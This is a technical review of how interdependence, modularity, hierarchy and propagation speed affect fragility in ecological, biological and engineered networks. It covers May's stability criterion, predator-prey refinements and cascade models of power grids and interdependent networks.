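# Complexity and fragility in evolved and engineered systems: the evidence on modularity, hierarchy and limited propagation speed

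## What complexity, fragility, modularity and propagation speed mean

In ecology, biology and engineering, a complex system has many parts whose behaviour depends on one another. Examples include cells, food webs, power grids and large computer programs. People who study such systems have long suspected that this dependence makes them fragile, because a failure in one part can spread to the others. They have also noticed that in many of these systems the parts form groups with few links between them, the groups sit inside larger groups or under a controlling part, and a disturbance in one group takes time to reach the next.

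Discussions of complexity and fragility often combine three claims: that interdependence raises fragility; that modularity, hierarchy and slow propagation lower it; and that systems come to have these architectures because they lower fragility. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for another.

Interdependence could make a system more fragile even if modules didn't make it less so. In *Modular networks emerge from multiconstraint optimization*, Pan and Sinha studied mathematical networks of 256 components with links of random strength, in which stronger links make a small disturbance more likely to grow. When they divided a network into modules joined by single links, keeping the average number of links per component fixed, it became unstable with weaker links than the undivided network did. Their explanation is that a network is only as stable as its least stable module,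 and more modules mean more chances of an unstable one. But when they started with a network that had one dominant hub, the same division made it more stable, because it replaced the one large hub with several small ones.

The claim about interdependence can also be wrong. *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of species loss with opposite results. Dunne and colleagues found that food webs with denser links were more robust, while Vieira and Almeida-Neto found that networks of mutually beneficial species were more robust when their links were sparser. A link can spread harm, but it can also provide a backup supply. Even in a system where links mostly serve as backups, a barrier between modules might still limit the spread of a disease.

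Modules can limit damage without having been built for that purpose. Shipbuilders install watertight bulkheads to limit flooding, but builders put up the inner walls of a house for privacy and to carry the roof, even though the walls also slow a fire. Pan and Sinha had a computer rewire networks of 64 components and 63 links, the fewest that keep 64 components connected. Searching for stability alone produced a simple chain rather than modules, and giving most weight to short paths produced a star, with every other component attached to one hub. Modules appeared only when stability and short paths both counted and links were scarce.

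The claim about origins requires only a limited version of the claim about architecture. If modules spread because they lowered fragility, they must have lowered it at some time, against some disturbance, but they may be useless against the disturbances that a system meets now.

### Components, links and modules

A component is whatever a researcher treats as a unit, such as a species, a gene, a generator or a function in a program. A link is a direct influence of one component on another. Interdependence is how much the state or working of one component depends on that of others, so it covers the strength of links as well as their number. Complexity has a looser meaning, but in mathematical work on stability it usually refers to some combination of the number of components, the share of possible links that exist and the strength of those links.

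Connectance (C) is the share of possible links that are present. *When is an ecological network complex?* (Poisot and Gravel, 2014) counts n(n − 1)/2 possible two-way links among n components. Two triangles joined by one link have six components and seven of 15 possible links, so C = 7/15, or 0.47. Ecologists more often divide by the square of the number of species, which gives 7/36, or 0.19, for seven feeding links among six species. Anyone comparing connectance across papers therefore has to check which denominator each one uses.

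Connectance also leaves out arrangement. Six components in a ring, with one extra link straight across, have the same C as the two triangles, yet few people would see two groups in the ring. A module is a group of components with more or stronger links to each other than to the rest. Modularity (Q) is the share of links that fall inside modules minus the share one would expect by chance. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum over all the modules s:

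Q = Σ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of links in the whole network, lₛ is the number inside module s, and dₛ is the sum of the link counts of the module's components. The squared term is the share of links expected inside the module by chance, if every component kept its number of links but had random partners.

Each triangle in the example has three of the seven links inside it. Two of its corners have two links and the third has three, which makes dₛ = 7, and 2L = 14. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², and

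Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36.

Treating all six components as a single module gives a modularity of 1 − 1 = 0. The best possible division of the ring with a link across it gives a modularity of only 0.12.

Fortunato and Barthélemy regard a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as usually a clear sign of real modules, but they warn that a random network can also score high through chance fluctuations. A value of Q is therefore informative only when compared with the values for random networks of the same size. Trees, which branch and never loop back, also score high, according to *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012). A search for the highest Q can also miss obvious modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 groups, each with five components that all link to one another, and a single link between neighbouring groups. Counting each group as a module gives Q = 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in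 pairs gives 0.888, so a program that maximizes Q wrongly chooses the pairs over the individual groups.

### Two senses of hierarchy

Hierarchy has no single accepted definition (Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek, 2012, *Hierarchy measure for complex networks*), but two senses matter here. In a nested hierarchy, modules consist of smaller modules, as a body consists of organs and organs of cells. In a control hierarchy, some components direct or check others. An army is both. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) lists the army, as a body of soldiers, under nesting and the flow of military commands under control. A system can also be nested without control, like a taxonomy of animals, or have dominance without nesting, like a pecking order.

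The difference matters for fragility. Mones and colleagues measure control hierarchy by calculating the share of other components that each component can reach along one-way links, and then how unequal those shares are. On a scale from 0 to 1, branching trees with every link pointing downwards averaged 0.997 and random networks 0.058. The component at the top of such a tree can affect everything below it, so a fault there can spread to the whole tree. A fault in a small nested module has to cross several boundaries before it reaches the whole system. Hierarchy could therefore lower fragility in an organisation's departments but not in its chain of command.

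The economist Herbert Simon used the term near-decomposability for systems in which interactions are strong and fast within parts but weak and slow between them. The concept combines modularity with the speed of interactions.

### Speed, reach and growth

Propagation speed is how quickly a change in one component reaches others. Reach is how many components the change ever affects, and gain is the factor by which it grows or shrinks at each step. Someone who describes a system as slow to spread trouble may mean any of the three. *Predicting the patterns of spatio-temporal signal propagation in complex networks* (2018) separates speed from size by defining a component's propagation time as the time it takes to complete a set fraction of its own eventual change, however small that change is.

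*Quantifying Transient Spreading Dynamics on Networks* (Wolter, Lünsmann and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a chain in which each component follows the one before it at a rate α and returns to normal by itself at a rate β. A disturbance at the head of the chain travels at α + β components per unit of time, and its total effect is multiplied by α/(α + β) at each step. A higher β therefore makes the disturbance travel faster but weaken more at each step.

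If α and β are both 1, the disturbance moves at speed 2 and loses half its strength at every step, so it covers ten steps in 5 units of time and arrives with 0.1% of its original effect. If α stays at 1 and β is 0.1, the speed drops to 1.1, but 91% of the strength survives each step. The disturbance then takes about 9 units of time to cover ten steps and arrives with 39% of its original effect. The slower disturbance does far more damage at a distance, so a designer who compared only speeds would choose the wrong chain.

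In that chain the gain is always below 1, because every component recovers on its own. When the gain is above 1, a disturbance grows with each step. At a gain of 1.1, it reaches 2.6 times its original size after ten steps and 117 times after fifty. These figures are the same whether each step takes a second or an hour. Slower steps help only if a person or an automatic mechanism uses the extra time to cut a link or repair the source. A disturbance cannot cross a missing link, whatever the gain, but it may still wreck the module where it began.

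### Measures of fragility

Fragility is how much function a system loses for a given disturbance, and robustness is the keeping of function under a stated class of disturbances. Both definitions have blanks in them. Schwarze and colleagues, who adapt a framework by Alderson and Doyle, name four that a researcher has to fill in: the system or the model of it, the measure of performance, the set of disturbances, and the way of scoring how little performance changes. The question "Are bacteria robust?" has no answer until then. Four measures recur in the research:

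- Local stability: whether the system returns to equilibrium after a very small disturbance. Researchers write the effects of components on one another near equilibrium as a matrix and check its eigenvalues, whose real parts give the rates at which disturbances grow or fade over time. All of the real parts must be negative.
- Cascade size: how many components fail in a cascade, a sequence in which each failure causes further failures.
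- Extinction risk: the chance that a population or species dies out, or the share of species that disappear after a researcher removes others.
- Loss under rare disturbances: the damage from the unusual or worst event. Schwarze and colleagues distinguish the maximum impact of a set of disturbances from its mean impact.

A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose there are 100 equally likely disturbances. One design loses 5% of its function in each. Another loses 1% in 99 of them and all of its function in the remaining one. The second design has a lower average loss, about 2% compared with 5%, even though it can fail completely.

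A locally stable system can still suffer short-term damage, even with only two species. In *Resilience, reactivity and variability*, Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman (2015) model two species that help each other very unequally. The pair is locally stable because every disturbance eventually dies away at a rate of 0.5 or faster, but some disturbances grow at first, at a rate of 0.3. If a species cannot survive below some minimum number, such a disturbance could wipe it out before recovery starts. Local stability also does not measure how a system responds to large shocks. For those, Menck and colleagues proposed basin stability, which *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) describes as an estimate of how large a set of starting states leads back to the same resting behaviour.

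The choice of disturbance matters as much. In *Complexity and fragility in ecological networks*, random removals of species from food webs caused almost no further extinctions, while directed removals quickly broke the same webs into fragments. Doyle and others call this pattern "robust yet fragile".

Field data show the same disagreement between measures. *Fast seasonal growth promotes regional stability by strengthening local temporal stability* reports a strong negative correlation between resistance to dry spells and recovery from them in the grasslands of Inner Mongolia. *Multidimensional responses of grassland stability to eutrophication* compares five measures of stability and finds that only four of the ten pairs correlate significantly for plant biomass under ordinary conditions. A study that finds modules lower fragility therefore supports that claim only for the measure it used.

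### What each kind of evidence can establish

A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions. A single counterexample, such as Pan and Sinha's random network, disproves the claim that modules always stabilise a system. But a model alone can't show that a real system meets its assumptions, and Schwarze and colleagues warn that many real systems have very different robustness from the well-studied models.

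Simulated evolution can show that a pressure is sufficient to produce modules, but not that it produced the modules found in nature. There is more than one candidate. Pan and Sinha obtained modules from the combination of scarce links, short paths and stability, whereas *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) derives them from environmental pressure combined with gene transfer between individuals.

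Controlled experiments with living populations come closest to testing cause and effect in nature, because the experimenter can change the links and hold much else constant. But these experiments are usually short and use small populations, so they mostly miss rare disturbances.

A survey of observed structure needs a baseline to establish that modules or hierarchies exist. *On the origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks* (Corominas-Murtra, Goñi and colleagues, 2013) compares the control hierarchies of 125 real networks with those of random networks. Most of the real networks fell within the range of the random ones, and the paper concludes that hierarchical order may be a by-product of random fluctuation. Gene-regulation and ecological networks were exceptions, which the paper attributes to functional constraints. This is a reason to look for a function in those two groups, but that function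 may have nothing to do with fragility.

Case reports of accidents and outages show that a particular route for failure existed. They are a poor guide to how often such routes matter, because people seldom write reports on failures that stop early.

Unlike ecologists, researchers who study AI systems can copy a network exactly, cut one connection and run both versions on the same input. This gives strong evidence about what the cut causes in that network, but it cannot show whether the result holds for a larger model or for many models working together.

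## Stability models: when more connections make a system unstable

In the 1950s most ecologists came to believe that complexity makes a natural community more stable. Robert MacArthur argued in 1955 that a food web is more stable when energy can take many paths through it, since a predator that loses one kind of prey can live on another. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (Dougoud, Vinckenbosch and colleagues, 2018) traces this argument to Odum and describes a second one from Elton, who pointed out that mathematical models of one predator and one prey fluctuate conspicuously. This supports the belief only if models with more species fluctuate less, which nobody had checked at the time.

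In 1970 Gardner and Ashby used a computer to simulate randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. The systems tended to be stable up to a critical connectance and then suddenly became unstable. Two years later Robert May extended the result to large systems with a short mathematical argument. Ecologists still disagree about what it means for real communities, a dispute known as the complexity-stability debate.

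### May's criterion

Suppose a community is at equilibrium and something slightly changes the size of one population. The populations linked to it change, then the populations linked to those, and some of the effects return to the first population. To find out whether the disturbance dies away, May wrote the direct effects as a matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each species. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of species j on the rate of change of species i, close to equilibrium. The entries on the diagonal describe self-regulation, the tendency of a species to return to its usual numbers by itself. May gave every species the same rate of self-regulation, d.

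For local stability, every eigenvalue of this matrix must have a negative real part. If two species with d = 1 help each other, each with a strength of 0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so every disturbance dies away. If the strength is 1.2, the eigenvalues are 0.2 and −2.2. An increase in one species then raises the other by enough to raise the first one further, so even a slight disturbance grows.

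Nobody could measure every entry for hundreds of species, so May drew the entries at random. Each species affects each other species with probability C, the connectance. The strengths of these effects average zero, with positive and negative values equally likely, and their typical size is σ (their standard deviation). May showed that a large system of S species is almost certainly stable if

σ√(SC) < d

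and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than d.

The criterion depends on how the eigenvalues of large random matrices are distributed. *Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) describes the simplest case, a matrix with N rows whose entries are independent and have variance 1/N. As N grows, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, centred on zero in the complex plane. May's entries give a disc of radius σ√(SC), and self-regulation moves the whole disc to the left by d. The system is stable if no part of the disc lies to the right of zero. The radius grows with the square root of SC because about SC other species act on each species, and their random effects partly cancel.

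With C = 0.1, σ = 0.3 and d = 1, a system of 100 species meets the criterion because 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, which is less than 1. A system of 120 species fails it because 0.3 × √12 = 1.04. The limit is 111 species, but it is sharp only for very large systems. Some random systems of 120 species would still be stable, but almost none with several hundred would be.

Raising connectance destabilizes a system just as adding species does. Doubling C to 0.2 halves the limit on the number of species to 55. A system can have twice as many links and remain equally stable if each link is about 29% weaker. May thought this fitted a pattern reported by the ecologist Ramón Margalef, that species in nature that interact with many others tend to interact only weakly with each.

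May derived his formula for large systems, but it also agreed fairly well with Gardner and Ashby's earlier simulations. For their settings, it gives a critical connectance of about 23% for four variables and 9% for ten. May reported that the two methods never differed by more than 30%.

### When two species affect each other in opposite ways

In May's model, the effect of one species on another is unrelated to the effect in return. In nature the two effects are usually related. A predator gains and its prey loses, competitors both lose, and mutualists, such as a plant and its pollinator, both gain.

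The pairing matters because it determines whether a disturbance is amplified or counteracted when it returns to the species where it began. In the two-species example, the system was unstable when each species helped the other with a strength of 1.2. If one species is instead a predator, with an effect of −1.2 on its prey, and the prey has an effect of 1.2 on the predator, then more prey leads to more predators, which reduce the number of prey. The populations oscillate, but the disturbance dies away at a rate of 1, as fast as it would if the two species had no link.

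Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, calculated how this affects a large system. They drew the strengths at random, as May had done, but gave the two effects in each pair opposite signs. The disc of eigenvalues then becomes a tall, narrow ellipse that extends only 36% as far to the right, and the criterion becomes σ√(SC) < 2.75d. In their example, with σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1, the limit rises from 40 species to about 304. When they gave both effects in each pair the same sign, creating a mixture of competition and mutualism, the limit fell to about 15.

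Allesina and Tang also searched for the largest system that was stable in at least half of 1,000 random trials. The table gives their results for C = 0.33, σ = 0.1 and d = 0.25.

| Kind of system | Criterion | Largest number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, links placed at random | σ√(SC) < 2.75d | 148 |
| Predator-prey, cascade food web | none derived | 125 |
| Predator-prey, niche food web | none derived | 75 |
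| May's random links | σ√(SC) < d | 26 |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | σ√(SC) < 0.61d | 11 |
| Mutualism | σ(S − 1)C < 1.25d | 8 |

For May's random links, the criterion predicts a limit of 19 species rather than 26, which shows how approximate it is for small systems. Mutualistic systems are the least stable because all the effects are positive, so none cancel. Their stability criterion therefore contains the number of links instead of its square root.

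The two food-web rows come from standard models of real food webs. In the cascade model, for example, species have a fixed order and eat only those below them. This added realism made the webs less stable, although ecologists had generally expected the opposite. Allesina and Tang caution that they gave all links the same average strength, whereas in nature a species with many kinds of prey usually has a weaker link to each. Their result therefore rules out a benefit from the shape of the web alone, but not from shape and link strength together.

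They also found that a large share of weak links makes predator-prey systems less stable, although ecologists had thought weak links stabilized communities. Weak links generally do less harm, but in these systems they also weaken the feedback that returns predator and prey to equilibrium. The published version, by Allesina and Tang (2012), adds that stable predator-prey networks can be arbitrarily large and complex if each predator and its prey are tightly coupled. Chen, Wang and Liu (2023) explain why with a general form of the criterion in *Stability of Ecological Systems*. When the interaction strengths average zero, the system is stable if σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair. When predator and prey are so tightly coupled that ρ approaches −1, the left side approaches zero and the limit on size disappears.

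All of these criteria use the average number of links, which can hide a hub, a component with far more links than the rest. Chen and colleagues report work by Yan and others in which very uneven numbers of links always made a system less stable, although moderate unevenness helped predator-prey systems. Patil and Meena (2026), in *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem*, examined networks of 2,000 components with a few hubs. The theorem gives each component a disc, centred on its self-regulation, with a radius equal to the summed strength of the effects on it. Every eigenvalue must lie in at least one disc. In the stable, unstable and borderline cases they show, the eigenvalue that decided stability lay in the disc of the largest hub. This fits Pan and Sinha's finding that modules stabilised a network when they replaced one dominant hub with several small ones.

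### Rearranging links into modules

May suggested that communities would be more likely to be stable if their interactions formed blocks. The table tests this on the earlier 100-species example. It applies his criterion to the block in each arrangement whose stability condition is hardest to meet, since a system of separate blocks is stable only if every block is.

| Arrangement | SC in that block | σ√(SC) |
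|---|---|---|
| One network of 100 species | 100 × 0.10 = 10 | 0.95 |
| Two blocks of 50, same number of links | 50 × 0.20 = 10 | 0.95 |
| Blocks of 75 and 25, same number of links | 75 × 0.16 = 12 | 1.04 |
| Two blocks of 50, links between them removed | 50 × 0.10 = 5 | 0.67 |

If the links between two equal blocks are moved inside them, each block is half as large as the original network but twice as densely connected, so the criterion's value stays the same. Only removing links improves it. Unequal blocks are worse than no blocks, because the larger block has more links per species than the original network had. Someone who compares a modular system with a more densely linked, non-modular one may therefore credit the modules with a benefit that comes from having fewer links.

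May's own example seems to contradict this. Using Gardner and Ashby's calculations, he compared communities of 12 species with a connectance of 15% to communities of three separate blocks, each with four species and a connectance of 45%. The unstructured communities had essentially no chance of being stable, while 35% of the communities in blocks were stable. But the criterion gives both arrangements the same value, since 12 × 0.15 and 4 × 0.45 are both 1.8, and that value is in the unstable range with Gardner and Ashby's settings.

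The blocks did better because they were tiny. For all three to be stable 35% of the time, each must be stable about 70% of the time. A block of four species can easily be stable by chance, but this becomes less likely as systems grow and the stability criterion becomes sharper. May warned that his examples should have only qualitative significance. The example supports very small separate modules, but it is little evidence about dividing a system of 1,000 components into two.

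Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) examined that larger case in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*. They built random communities of 1,000 species with C = 0.2 and divided each into two groups. They varied modularity in 20 steps, from its minimum, with as many links as possible between the groups, to its maximum, with as many as possible within them. At each step they made 50 such matrices and 50 without groups, keeping the overall connectance and the distribution of link strengths the same. They left out self-regulation, so the largest real part of any eigenvalue was the amount of self-regulation the system would need to be stable. They divided this amount for the structured systems by the amount for the unstructured ones, and a ratio below 1 meant that the structure helped stability.

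The result depended on the sizes of the groups and on the mean effect of one species on another:

- If the groups were equal and the mean effect was zero or positive, modularity made no difference.
- If the groups were equal and the mean effect was negative, as in a community with a lot of competition, modularity helped moderately.
- If the groups were unequal, the benefit shrank and could become a harm. With a mean effect of zero or above, modularity always harmed.

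Completely separating a community into equal groups reduces the self-regulation it needs for stability by about 10%, according to the standard formulas for random matrices, if the mean effect is −1, σ = 1 and effects within pairs are uncorrelated. A negative effect that all species share does little to destabilise a community. Instability comes mainly from variation around that effect, including the variation between pairs that have a link and pairs that don't. Separation reduces this variation within each group by packing the links more densely.

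Grilli and colleagues found a much larger effect at the other extreme, where all links run between the groups and the mean effect is negative. With the same settings, this system needs about seven times as much self-regulation to be stable as an unstructured one. An increase in one group suppresses the other, which then does less to suppress the first. A designer would therefore gain far more stability by avoiding this arrangement than by perfecting the modules.

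They repeated the simulations with a version of the cascade food web, in which species eat only smaller ones. The benefit of modules was now practically negligible, while the harmful effects remained. They also tested the shapes of real networks and found that the same shape could be more or less stable than a random one, depending on the strengths assigned to its links. So without data on link strengths, modules in an observed network are not evidence that the network is more stable. They are even weaker evidence that modules arose because they made it stable.

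### Which species survive

Thébault and Fontaine (2010), in *Stability of Ecological Communities and the Architecture of Mutualistic and Trophic Networks*, simulated the populations in 7,200 networks of plants and animals. Some networks were trophic, meaning the animals ate the plants, and others were mutualistic, meaning both sides benefited, as in pollination. They let species die out until each community reached equilibrium. Then they measured persistence (the share of species still present) and resilience (the speed of recovery from a disturbance) rather than local stability.

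More species and more links raised persistence and resilience in mutualistic networks but lowered both in trophic ones. Modularity made trophic networks recover faster but reduced persistence in mutualistic ones. Nestedness, in which specialists interact with a subset of the partners that generalists have, made mutualistic networks recover faster but reduced persistence in trophic ones.

Much of the effect of connectance on persistence came through these patterns. In mutualistic networks its total effect was 0.47 on a standardized scale, of which 0.43 arose because networks with more links were less modular. The direct effect was only 0.07.

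Thébault and Fontaine suggest an explanation based on shared partners. If two plants have the same herbivore, growth in one plant feeds more herbivores, which eat more of the other. Modules limit this harm by reducing the number of shared herbivores. If two plants have the same pollinator, growth in one supports more pollinators, which also visit the other, so separating the plants into different modules limits a benefit.

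Allesina and Tang found that mutualism and nestedness both reduce stability, but their result need not conflict with these. They drew their matrices at random, whereas Thébault and Fontaine first let the populations change and then measured the communities that remained. Extinctions had made the surviving trophic networks more modular and lowered their connectance, and the opposite had happened in the mutualistic networks. A pattern can therefore become common because communities without it lose species, with no selection between whole communities. Real herbivore and pollinator networks differ in the same directions, although the difference in modularity was not significant once Thébault and Fontaine controlled for each species' number of links.

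Rohr and colleagues (2014) found a similar result for mutualism using a third measure, the range of conditions under which all the species in a mutualistic community can coexist. That range was widest when the network was as nested as possible, and most of the observed networks they examined were close to the best arrangement.

### Judging a particular system

A criterion such as May's describes most members of a large family of random systems, but it can be a poor guide to a particular system whose links are known. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, analyzes stability with a method that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 and that became practical for large systems in the 1990s.

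A system is locally stable if some measure of its distance from equilibrium shrinks at every moment after any small disturbance. Thorne uses measures of the form V = yᵀPy, where y is the list of deviations from equilibrium and the matrix P weights them. P must be positive definite, so that V is above zero for every disturbance. If J is the matrix of effects, JᵀP + PJ must also be negative definite, so that V always falls. A suitable P exists exactly when all the eigenvalues of J have negative real parts. The method therefore works only for systems that are already stable, where it can show what keeps them stable.

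The simplest certificate gives every species equal weight. If a predator gains b from its prey and the prey loses c, their interaction then affects whether V falls only through the imbalance (b − c)/2. If b and c are both 0.9, the imbalance is zero, and a system of such pairs is stable at any size if every species has some self-regulation. This is the extreme case of the tight coupling that Allesina and Tang described. When the imbalances are not all zero, the system is certainly stable if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of imbalances is less than the weakest self-regulation.

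The effects of real predators and prey on each other rarely balance exactly, so Thorne also allows the weights to differ. If a predator gains 0.2 and its prey loses 0.8, counting the predator's deviation four times as heavily balances the two effects, since 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. But each predator has only one weight, which must balance its effects with all of its prey at once, so whether suitable weights exist depends on the whole food web.

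A third certificate gives a minimum rate of recovery, which distinguishes a system that recovers quickly from one that is stable but recovers very slowly.

Thorne's abstract presents the approach as countering the broad conclusion behind the complexity-stability debate, but Thorne ends the paper more cautiously, writing that the approach opens new lines of investigation "rather than negating the results of May". The cautious version is better supported, because Thorne shows how a large system could be stable and how to check a given one, but does not apply the certificates to a measured community. There is also some evidence that the conditions are hard to meet. Chen and colleagues cite work by Barabás and others in which food webs based on real data were stable only if most of their species had strong self-regulation.

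### What local stability leaves out

May's matrix describes how species affect one another close to equilibrium. These effects may change after a large shock, as when a predator switches to other prey because its usual prey has become scarce. A locally stable community can therefore collapse after a drought that halves several populations at once. Chen and colleagues note that Lyapunov's approach can in principle handle large disturbances, but nobody has a general method for finding a suitable measure of distance from equilibrium.

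A structure that helps a network withstand small disturbances may make it more vulnerable to a large one, such as the loss of a whole species. *Reinterpreting the relationship between number of species and number of links connects community structure and stability* reports a trade-off between local stability and robustness to the removal of species. An analysis of 435 observed networks confirmed the trade-off, which was stronger in mutualistic networks than in trophic ones.

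A more basic problem is that May assumed an equilibrium with every species present. Dougoud and colleagues asked how often such an equilibrium exists. They used the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model in which each population's growth depends on its own size and the sizes of the others. An equilibrium of these equations can give some species a negative population, which is impossible in nature, so an equilibrium is feasible only if all the populations are positive.

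For random interactions, and with the growth rates most favourable to coexistence, they found that the probability of a feasible equilibrium is approximately

Φ(√(d² − k²)/k)^S

where k stands for σ√(SC) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that d = 1 and k = 0.5, half of May's limit. Each species then has a 96% chance of a positive population. All of them do in about 65% of systems with ten species, but in only 1.4% of systems with 100. For the system of 100 species with k = 0.95, which met May's criterion, the chance is practically zero. In such a model the equilibrium usually fails to exist long before complexity makes it unstable.

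Dougoud and colleagues show that May's criterion still holds for random systems that have a feasible equilibrium. But a large community that has survived belongs to a small and unusual group, which changes what one should conclude from it. Soon after May published, Roberts simulated only systems with feasible equilibria and found that stability increased with the number of species.

Dougoud and colleagues also found that communities of any size can have a feasible and stable equilibrium if links weaken faster than 1/√(SC) as they become more numerous.

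## Cascade models: how one failure spreads through a network

May's criterion describes small disturbances in a system whose components all keep working. A cascade model starts with at least one component that has failed completely, and researchers use it to calculate how many others will fail as a result. They have built such models for power grids, banks, the Internet and the spread of fashions. Every cascade model has a failure rule, which specifies when the failure of some components makes another fail.

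### The branching calculation

The simplest rule is that each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure causes R others, those cause R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + ... = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 10 if R is 0.9, and 100 if R is 0.99, so this 10% increase in R makes the average cascade ten times as large. If R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, so a cascade can continue until it runs out of components.

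Most cascades are much smaller than the average. Suppose the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the usual distribution for counts of independent chance events. Then 41% of cascades end with the first failure when R = 0.9, and 33% do when R = 1.1. Even at R = 1.1, 82% of cascades eventually die out on their own. An operator who sees mostly isolated failures therefore can't easily tell whether R is above or below 1.

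If failures spread link by link, dividing a network into modules without removing any links barely changes R at the start of a cascade. But a cascade that starts in a module of 50 components cannot exceed 50 failures unless it crosses to another module. This limit matters little if R is 0.9 and the average cascade is 10 failures, but it matters a great deal if R is above 1.

### Watts's threshold model

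The branching calculation assumes that each failure acts independently of the others. The sociologist Duncan Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied what happens when a component responds to all its neighbours together. He had in mind people who copy their neighbours' choice of restaurant or technology, but he regarded failures in power grids as part of the same class of problem. His simulations work as follows:

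1. Link the components at random, with an average of z links each.
2. Give each component a threshold, such as 18%.
3. Make one component fail.
4. Check the others in random order. A component fails if the share of its neighbours that have failed is at least its threshold, and it never recovers.
5. Stop when no more components can fail.

At the start, almost every component has at most one failed neighbour. If the threshold is 18%, one failed neighbour is enough to make a component with five neighbours fail (20%), but not a component with six (17%). Watts calls a component vulnerable if a single failed neighbour can make it fail. A small initial failure can cause a very large cascade only if enough vulnerable components are linked to one another.

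This condition amounts to a value of R. A randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to a component with many links, in proportion to its number of links, k. If that component is vulnerable, the failure can continue along its other k − 1 links. Averaging over all the components gives

R = Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ / z

where pₖ is the share of components with k links and ρₖ is the share of those that are vulnerable. The table shows what this formula gives for a random network with a threshold of 18%.

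| Average number of links (z) | R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Large cascades are possible only when the average number of links per component is between about 1 and 5.8. With fewer links, the network consists of small fragments, and a failure cannot spread beyond the fragment where it began. With more links, one failed neighbour is too small a share of a component's neighbours to make most components fail.

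Inside this range, a cascade that spreads through the vulnerable components usually goes on to reach the others, which now have several failed neighbours, enough to exceed their thresholds. In Watts's simulations of 10,000 components, large cascades covered nearly all of the connected part of the network, even when only a small share of its components were vulnerable. Watts found this surprising and offered only a tentative explanation.

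When the average number of links per component is near the lower limit for large cascades, cascade sizes follow a power law, with cascades of at least 40 components about half as common as those of at least 10. Near the upper limit, almost all cascades are tiny, but a very few reach nearly every component. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 components with an average of 6.14 links, close to the upper limit for networks of that size. Only one trial produced a large cascade, which spread to the whole system. Before that trial, nobody could have distinguished the network from a very stable one.

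Adding links near the upper limit therefore makes large cascades rarer but bigger. The links reduce fragility if we measure it by how often large cascades occur, but until the network passes the limit, they increase fragility if we measure it by the worst case.

The upper limit exists because Watts defined the threshold as a share of neighbours. If each failed neighbour instead had a 20% chance of making a component fail, as in a simple model of disease, R would be 0.2 times the average number of links, so extra links would always raise R and never protect the network.

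### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that cannot work without each other. Its example is a power grid and the computer network that controls it, which runs on the grid's electricity.

In the model, each component of network A has one partner in network B. A component fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network. If some components of A fail, their partners in B fail too. The damage cuts small fragments of A off from the main group, and those fragments fail along with their partners in B. Because B has different links, these losses cut off a different set of components there, whose partners in A then fail. The failures go back and forth until both networks have the same surviving group or nothing is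 left.

With an average of four links per component, a single large random network keeps a main group until it has lost 75% of its components. According to the equations that Buldyrev and colleagues derived, two such networks that depend on each other collapse after an initial loss of about 39%. If the initial loss is 38%, about 37% of the components still work at the end. If it is 40%, none do. The share still working then falls, stage by stage, as follows:

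60%, 53%, 43%, 39%, 36%, 34%, 33%, 31%, 30%, 28%, 27%, 25%, 22%, 18%, 11%, 0%.

The losses slow down midway through the cascade, and an observer might think the networks were settling. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest stopping the cascade during this slow stage, when a small effort might be enough.

The model supports the claim that interdependence raises fragility, but its failure rules make the dependence unusually severe. Each component relies on a single partner and has no backup. A component also fails if it is cut off from the main group, so a town with its own generator would lose power as soon as it was disconnected from the national grid. This second rule excludes one of the main possible benefits of modules, that some of them might keep working alone.

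### Links that absorb shocks

A link can also carry away part of a load that would otherwise cause a failure. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht studied this in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), using the sandpile model, which physicists introduced in 1987. Units of load, or grains of sand, land on components at random. In the version Brummitt and colleagues used, a component with k links topples when it holds k grains, sending one to each neighbour. A few grains disappear on the way, which stops the load from building up forever.

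In the long run, a component with k links is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1. A new grain therefore topples it with probability 1/k, and a toppling component sends out k grains. On average, one grain leads to one more, so R is 1 apart from the small loss. The load builds up until the system reaches this critical value, so nobody has to set R.

Brummitt and colleagues applied the model to random networks and to two real power grids in the southeastern United States. The grids had 439 and 504 buses, the points where power lines meet, and only eight links between them. Adding a few links between two separate networks made the largest cascades in each one rarer, because each network could pass excess load to the other. Adding too many links made these large cascades more common again, because cascades could enter more easily from the neighbouring network. Each new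 link also raised the capacity of the components it joined, so the whole system held more load.

An intermediate number of links is therefore best for each network separately but not for the two together, because the added load causes larger cascades across the combined system. A grid owner who protects only their own customers might build links that increase the risk of a blackout in both grids. Networks with more capacity also cause larger cascades in those with less, so owners could end up competing to add capacity.

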